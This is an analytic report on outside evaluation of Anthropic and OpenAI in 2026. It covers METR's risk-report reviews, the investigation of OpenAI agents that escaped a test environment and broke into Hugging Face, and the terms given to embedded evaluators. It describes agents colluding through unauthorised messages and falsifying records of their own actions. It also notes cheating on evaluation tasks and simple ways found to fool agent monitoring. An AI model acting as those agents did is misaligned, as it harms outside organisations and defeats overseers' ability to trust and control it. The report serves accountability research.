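METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It had minor objections to how Anthropic handled the redactions. It thought one of the four passages labelled "intellectual property" was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have labelled the fifth redaction as protecting operational security as well as public safety. It also thought Anthropic could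 have released some information from one passage with little downside.

METR withdrew or softened some criticisms after Anthropic privately gave it information not shared with readers, and it usually noted where this had happened. Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in one of its own sabotage tests. The model had probably done worse on that test than Anthropic reported, which was mildly reassuring, but the disclosure made METR slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in the other experiments.

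Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of this review but did not use it. METR did reword one minor criticism to reveal less about how the model's scale and training had changed.

#### May 2026 and an unwelcome finding

Anthropic kept the veto for the next review, which was more clearly unfavorable to the company. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff on whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", which covers everything from almost impossible to nearly even odds.

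Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on outside evidence, including its own tests, and judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish that conclusion.

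Anthropic did not veto the review or redact anything. METR published two versions of the review, one assessing the report as it stood and one assuming that Anthropic would correct the survey result. In its summary, METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first, which keeps the criticism.

| Work | Who made the case about risk | Company's power over publication | What readers learned about redactions |
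|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Anthropic | Check for confidential information; no changes | Marked in Anthropic's text, with METR's verdict |
| March 2026 review | Anthropic | Redaction and general veto; one criticism reworded | Five footnotes, with METR's verdict |
| May 2026 review | Anthropic | Redaction and general veto; neither used | No redactions for METR to assess |
| Pilot report, May 2026 | METR | No approval right, but control of its own non-public facts and a silent exit | Only those METR considered highly relevant |

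In the pilot, a company couldn't stop METR from publishing, which seems a clear gain in independence, since METR had said it wanted to get rid of general vetoes. However, a company could withdraw without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic could have blocked the March and May reviews, but it allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. If a review had never appeared, people could have noticed and asked why. For a reader interested in one particular company, that arrangement may be better than the pilot's.

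### Access without accountability

One argument for the pilot's terms is that METR had little bargaining power. The newsletter article points out that no US federal framework required developers to undergo independent assessment of their internal use of AI. METR therefore had to offer terms that companies would accept, and letting them withdraw silently made joining less risky.

The access also produced findings that were uncomfortable for the companies. On the hardest evaluation tasks, 16% of the successful runs involved cheating. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic found fairly simple ways to disable or fool the company's monitoring of its agents. METR says the depth of access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The pilot also covered models in internal use, which can begin months before a public release, so it could reveal problems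 earlier than a review timed to the release.

It is less clear that the silent exit was necessary. METR says it chose to offer one to preserve working relationships, and does not say that any company insisted on it. Anthropic had already accepted reviews that METR could discuss openly. Google, Meta or OpenAI might have declined to take part without a silent exit, but outsiders cannot tell.

The case against relying on such a pilot is that no developer had to join, answer fully or stay. If METR suspected that an answer was incomplete, it could ask again or say so in print, subject to the company's control over its non-public information. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it model access and usage credits. It also needs their cooperation for the next assessment. METR had already written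 in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

The newsletter proposes that Congress require "what METR had to ask for". A legal duty could prevent companies from withdrawing silently and make their refusals public, but it would not by itself ensure that their answers were complete. That would also require giving the assessor the power to inspect records and penalizing false statements. METR itself asks only for clearer standards for what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public.

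The pilot is better evidence that companies will accept this kind of scrutiny once than that they will keep accepting it. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but the published terms do not oblige the four companies to return. Outside review did not become automatic even at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

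## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

After estimating in its pilot what agents inside AI companies might do, METR now had to establish what some of them had done, mostly from records that OpenAI held. In a 29 July update to its disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, would assess the models' behaviour. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist did the work and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26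 August.

### The dates and questions in scope

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, so press reports such as *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describe the scope as a single week.

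Within those dates, the investigators could answer seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last of the seven questions to be included. The other six were similar to questions METR had published a day before the two sides reached their agreement.

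The dates the investigation covered left out important events before and after them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents leaving one another unauthorised messages during training in May, and agents gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters between 13 and 19 July. In a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said the later break-in was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

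The questions also excluded the company's own conduct. OpenAI says in its technical report that on 27 June staff linked suspicious network activity to a cybersecurity test, and that the on-call responders saw no need to stop the test. That day falls within the agreed dates, but METR and Redwood could not assess the decision because the seven questions were about the agents. OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were also out of scope. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings of its own investigation.

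In September, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited the posts in a letter that also asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information. The researchers who found the posts suggested that OpenAI knew of them by June, which would put at least some of the posts before the investigation's start date.

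### Two days that became six

The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, the only place where they could read the agents' logs. They arrived on the evening of 29 July and began with about 80 transcripts and about 150,000 entries from the message board the agents had used to communicate. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, the full message board, which had 1.2 million entries.

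OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. Transcripts chosen this way can show how an attack unfolded, but they are weak evidence of how many agents took part or what the others were doing. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the data was.

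On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but said they were willing to proceed with the data they had if they could clearly describe its gaps. OpenAI said it would need substantial additional time to reconstruct everything they had asked for, so it chose to have them proceed with the existing data and invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

After that visit, the investigators had a rough measure of how much was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and judged that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of those 15, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages clearly about the attack. It traced a quarter of them to the agents that wrote them and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the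 relevant activity.

OpenAI shared this estimate on 12 August and invited the investigators back. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board. Some were already in the earlier set, and the total came to about 1,300.

The additional transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They found such falsification in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the New York Times that the team's view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. A report written after the two planned days would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity and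 would have missed the falsified records.

OpenAI extended the access by invitation, and it deserves some credit for measuring the gap itself and filling most of it. The investigators also had some bargaining power, because they could publish that they had seen only a minority of the evidence. That would have embarrassed OpenAI, which had already announced an outside assessment. The announcement also made it hard for OpenAI to withdraw unnoticed, as a company could have done in METR's pilot.

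### What the investigators could verify

The investigators could check whether the final transcripts were complete because the message board was a separate record. If OpenAI had left out an agent's transcript, that agent's messages would still have been on the board, but they would not have matched any of the transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 messages, this time from 7 to 13 July. They found the action that produced the message in 93 cases, attributed six more messages to an agent in their transcripts without finding the action, and could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board that week. Many transcripts had stretches missing, so they estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity. The sample is fairly small, and if coverage is measured by the 93 located actions,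 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%.

This is good evidence against careless or one-sided omission. It is weaker evidence against deliberate concealment, because OpenAI supplied both records and could have removed an agent from each, though nobody has reported any sign that it did. The test covers only the main board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, but the investigators thought only a small minority of the relevant messages were sent there. The investigators could not rule out that agents had altered the board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that stored it.

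### What they took on trust

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed no evidence to the contrary, but they could not compare the transcripts with the originals because they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They could only ask for datasets, which OpenAI staff then assembled.

The outside investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming. The interviews helped them understand how staff had assembled the data, but much of what they heard was still OpenAI's account of its own records.

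About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a better reason for refusing access than most, because the danger was in running the model, and an evaluator's promise of secrecy would not reduce it. But without access, the investigators could not test whether the model would behave the same way again, or worse, in slightly different circumstances. They also relied on OpenAI's statement that it had never intended to release the model.

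The investigators also had to trust an OpenAI model because they had so little time. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have its GPT-5.6 Sol model do much of the reading. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

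GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them, though they noticed no instance of it.

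The investigators ran twelve automated searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. They did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of these searches, including one for attempts to evade security checks. They thought human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors. The short visits therefore probably made the findings less reliable as well as narrower.

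The investigators could not take the logs away, and by the third visit they had been unable to repeat some of their earlier experiments on the full dataset. They will need OpenAI's permission to check any finding that a critic challenges.

### OpenAI's control over the published report

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted. The investigators decided what was important, as METR had in its pilot.

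The private version of the report, written for OpenAI, contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Readers therefore depend on the investigators' interpretation of reasoning that was sometimes obscure. In a few places, the investigators marked phrases whose meaning they were unsure of.

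OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. As a separate check on completeness, the investigators calculated that interruptions had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the message board. They then lowered the estimate to between 3% and 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers cannot check the adjustment. The lower figure fits the results of the message test.

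The investigators sent OpenAI several drafts and changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. OpenAI used their findings in its own analysis. OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as the investigators' report without showing it to them first, and they had no remit to confirm its claims.

Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This concern affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They say they still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

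Both statements can be true, but readers can't see an earlier draft, so they can't tell how much the wording softened. The report's praise for OpenAI's openness deserves the most caution because it is most likely to reassure the next developer considering whether to invite outside evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

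### What METR had asked for

METR had published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. It wanted companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. The table compares the access METR proposed, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, with the access OpenAI provided.

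| METR's proposal | Access in the OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of activity on the main board for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data for similar incidents | None |
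| Find the cause in training and judge whether the planned fixes would address it | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

METR suggested that even more thorough investigations could include removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. It also accepted that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and the August report did this well. The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Earlier accounts had described it as an attempt to steal the answers.

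METR had also proposed to explain why the agents behaved this way, but the investigation could not do so. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI says that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the behaviour probably began when models trained to work in teams also tried to collaborate on tasks they were supposed to do alone. This is plausible, and one OpenAI researcher mentioned a similar possibility to the investigators. But METR and Redwood saw none of the training data and could not test it. They also could not judge whether OpenAI's fixes would address the cause.

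### The dispute over independence

OpenAI calls the work an independent investigation. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Their article, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), calls for a federal body with powers like those of aircraft accident investigators. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, argued that trade secrets don't make such access impossible, since outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also care about intellectual property.

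The criticism continued when OpenAI announced further outside assessments in November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what it covered. The article, which was mainly about the new agreements, also called the August investigation "not exactly a complete study".

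Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set an "excellent precedent", and few outsiders have seen so much of what went on inside an AI company during a serious failure. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions and gave them more than a thousand raw transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. It also raised their data-processing rate limit tenfold between the first visit and the third.

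The critics are right that OpenAI set the terms. It chose the period covered, agreed to only some of the questions, selected the evidence and could remove non-public facts from the report, so the investigation was not independent in the way an accident board's would be. But these terms don't show that OpenAI dictated the findings. The report describes about 700 agents joining an attack and others falsifying records, and it states what the investigators could not check. It is reasonable to rely on the report for what the agents did that week, but not for an outside verdict on OpenAI's handling of the incident, which the investigators had no authority to give.

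The agreement did not require anyone to repeat the investigation, so its strength as a precedent depends on what developers do after later incidents. In an encouraging early sign, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that METR was investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations. OpenAI's own practice was less consistent. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI also let METR and Redwood examine its system for monitoring agents between 21 July and 11 August, but the two groups could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

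## Evaluators embedded inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access close to that of the developer's own staff. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could read only the records OpenAI staff assembled for them. Embedded evaluators can look for records themselves, so the developer has less control over what they find. The developer can still try to control what they publish, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of autumn 2026 negotiating with evaluators over this.

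Earlier terms had been restrictive. In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation (METR, 2026).

### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to bring outside evaluators into his company. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. Anthropic said the evaluators' access would be comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide. They would be able to watch training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

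OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". These were public statements, not contracts, so evaluators could quote them in negotiations but had no obvious way to enforce them.

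### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Evaluators soon published their own terms. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum dated 18 September, sets five conditions. More than 100 people initially signed it, and the number had passed 200 by mid-October. Signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as leaders of evaluation groups such as Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce. Transluce later reached an agreement with OpenAI, so the letter was partly an opening position in a negotiation.

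One condition is independence. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them in a way that depends on their findings, though a flat fee would be acceptable. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, fits this condition poorly. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

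Developers should also let in several organisations with expertise in different risks, and allow them to say publicly where they disagree with one another or with company staff. This would make it harder for a developer to rely on one lenient evaluator. It would also help readers, since a second opinion is most useful when they can't see the evidence themselves.

The transparency condition covers evaluators' methods, findings and terms of access. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The developer would have a limited time to request redactions, and could request them only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, personal privacy, security or public safety. The exception for intellectual property leaves a large problem unsolved, because the details of a training method can be both a trade secret and the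 best evidence of a risk.

Evaluators also need protection from retaliation when they choose reasonable methods or reach unflattering conclusions. The signatories mention lawsuits and loss of funding, but they do not specifically mention the easiest retaliation for a developer, letting the agreement lapse.

The remaining condition is that evaluators have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees. Evaluators should have the systems, data, tools and office space that senior staff use for similar risk assessments, and should be able to talk to staff one to one. The only exceptions would be to protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

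### Bargaining over publication

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a further commitment by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page document included independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But the signatories did not specify how the evaluations should work. A company could plausibly comply by hiring one evaluator, giving it a narrow question and keeping the right to approve its report.

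On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. Its two anonymous sources said the companies feared that embedded staff would carry proprietary information to rivals. The parties had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because experienced evaluators are scarce, such a ban could have forced groups like METR to choose between the two companies.

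The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

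These replies confirm much of the report. Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI's denial did not rule out extensive redaction. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October, five days before the story appeared, so publication can't have caused the change, though the reporters' questions might have contributed. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

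### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, as Reuters reported:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; evaluators may publicly challenge redactions |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier. Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside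 large banks, though METR has no comparable legal powers.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information. This is a clear improvement on METR's pilot with four developers, in which the public learned only about redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

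Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture were off limits to METR, but a brief report by CNA describes customer data, privileged information and certain architectural details as areas that Anthropic may redact. The difference matters because if METR can see this material, it can use it to reach a conclusion and tell readers that Anthropic removed the evidence, whereas if it can't, it may not know what it is missing.

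Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review, so SecureBio has to impress the company it is reviewing. Anthropic can defend a trial period as a way to check that a new evaluator protects secrets, but it could judge this from how SecureBio handles information, without controlling what SecureBio publishes.

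### What METR published by early November

METR published four pieces about Anthropic and OpenAI between 15 October and 5 November, but none came from the new embedded programme.

On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August risk report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, under older terms that let the company veto the review or redact any part of it, though it did neither. They expected future work to be done under different terms.

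Two days later, METR and Redwood published a summary of their summer pilot inside OpenAI. According to CNA, each had sent one researcher, and OpenAI escorted them on its premises and gave them devices that stayed there. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the published summary described the work only broadly.

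#### The assessment of Anthropic's speed

The most revealing publication was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

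METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, its models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but called this very uncertain.

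Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it announced in October, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It described the redactions in its summary without contesting them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

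McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious reason to keep the details from the public, but it also suits a company protecting its lead. A second evaluator could examine the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it agreed with METR, with little extra risk of a leak.

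METR's access did produce an unflattering finding. Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

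METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have found the difference between the two versions.

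Anthropic let this criticism appear in the month it planned to sell shares to the public. That is encouraging, but investors may welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast. A finding that threatened the sale would have been a stronger test of the evaluators' access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

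Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

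Balesni gave a similar account. He wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied leaking any. The researchers wrote in their joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI rejected the claim that it had punished the researchers for raising safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also alleged a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their letter, but gave no details. It said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising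 contracts with them.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder, because employees who don't know what they may share have good reason to say less in interviews. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Whistleblower law may protect some disclosures, but evaluators also need ordinary, candid conversations that employees wouldn't consider whistleblowing.

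### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called a first phase of embedded assessments. It said assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needed. These could include model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the companies' announcements.

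Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on testing, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

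METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which the company trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have tentatively agreed on a further review of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

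Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to follow this with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would give Transluce broader access and information about how test results influence decisions to release models.

Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and I struggle to see it as outside scrutiny. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

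#### Apollo's rule for staff conversations

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that a training run accidentally rewarded models for hiding mistakes. If Apollo finds this in the training records, it can report the finding, subject to redactions. If it can't confirm the claim itself, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the researcher said.

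The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken and an evaluator shouldn't publish an office rumour as a fact about the company. The right to disclose a refusal also puts some pressure on OpenAI, because readers may suspect that it is hiding bad news. The amount of pressure depends on how specific Apollo can be, since readers would learn very little from "OpenAI declined to attest to one statement about training."

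But some of the most valuable things employees know are never written down. A manager might have dismissed a warning in a meeting. Apollo would then need OpenAI to confirm an account that embarrasses the company. If only a few people knew about the meeting, asking for an attestation might also reveal who had spoken. After the October dismissals, employees could reasonably worry about being identified.

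OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, does not specify who makes the final decision if Apollo thinks a request is unjustified.

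### How the terms compare with the pledges

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of internal risk assessment teams | Selected resources for each assessment |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed questions, mostly about alignment and safeguards |
| Announced length | None | Apollo: four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Staff conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo needs an attestation or independent proof to publish |
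| Publication | No veto over METR | Apollo: two reports; Transluce: nothing on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Defined categories, which METR may dispute publicly | Apollo: confidential information, with the effect explained |

Anthropic largely kept Amodei's promise in METR's case. METR has access close to an employee's and can publish without approval. The terms still fall short of the Forum's letter, which would allow exceptions to access only for third parties' data. METR was also the only evaluator in the highest tier, so the public could not compare it with another that had similar access. For evaluators in the lowest tier, the promise of publication "without editorial control" remains unfulfilled.

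OpenAI's evaluators are more varied than Anthropic's, with four organisations that have different skills. But OpenAI gives them less than the employee-level access that Anthropic promised and Altman said OpenAI would match. Mowshowitz points out that evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. None of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would be hard to judge without wider access to messages and staff.

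All three dismissed researchers called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni wrote that, in the week he left, he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge. OpenAI instead presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which they may well do, since the accord requires so little.

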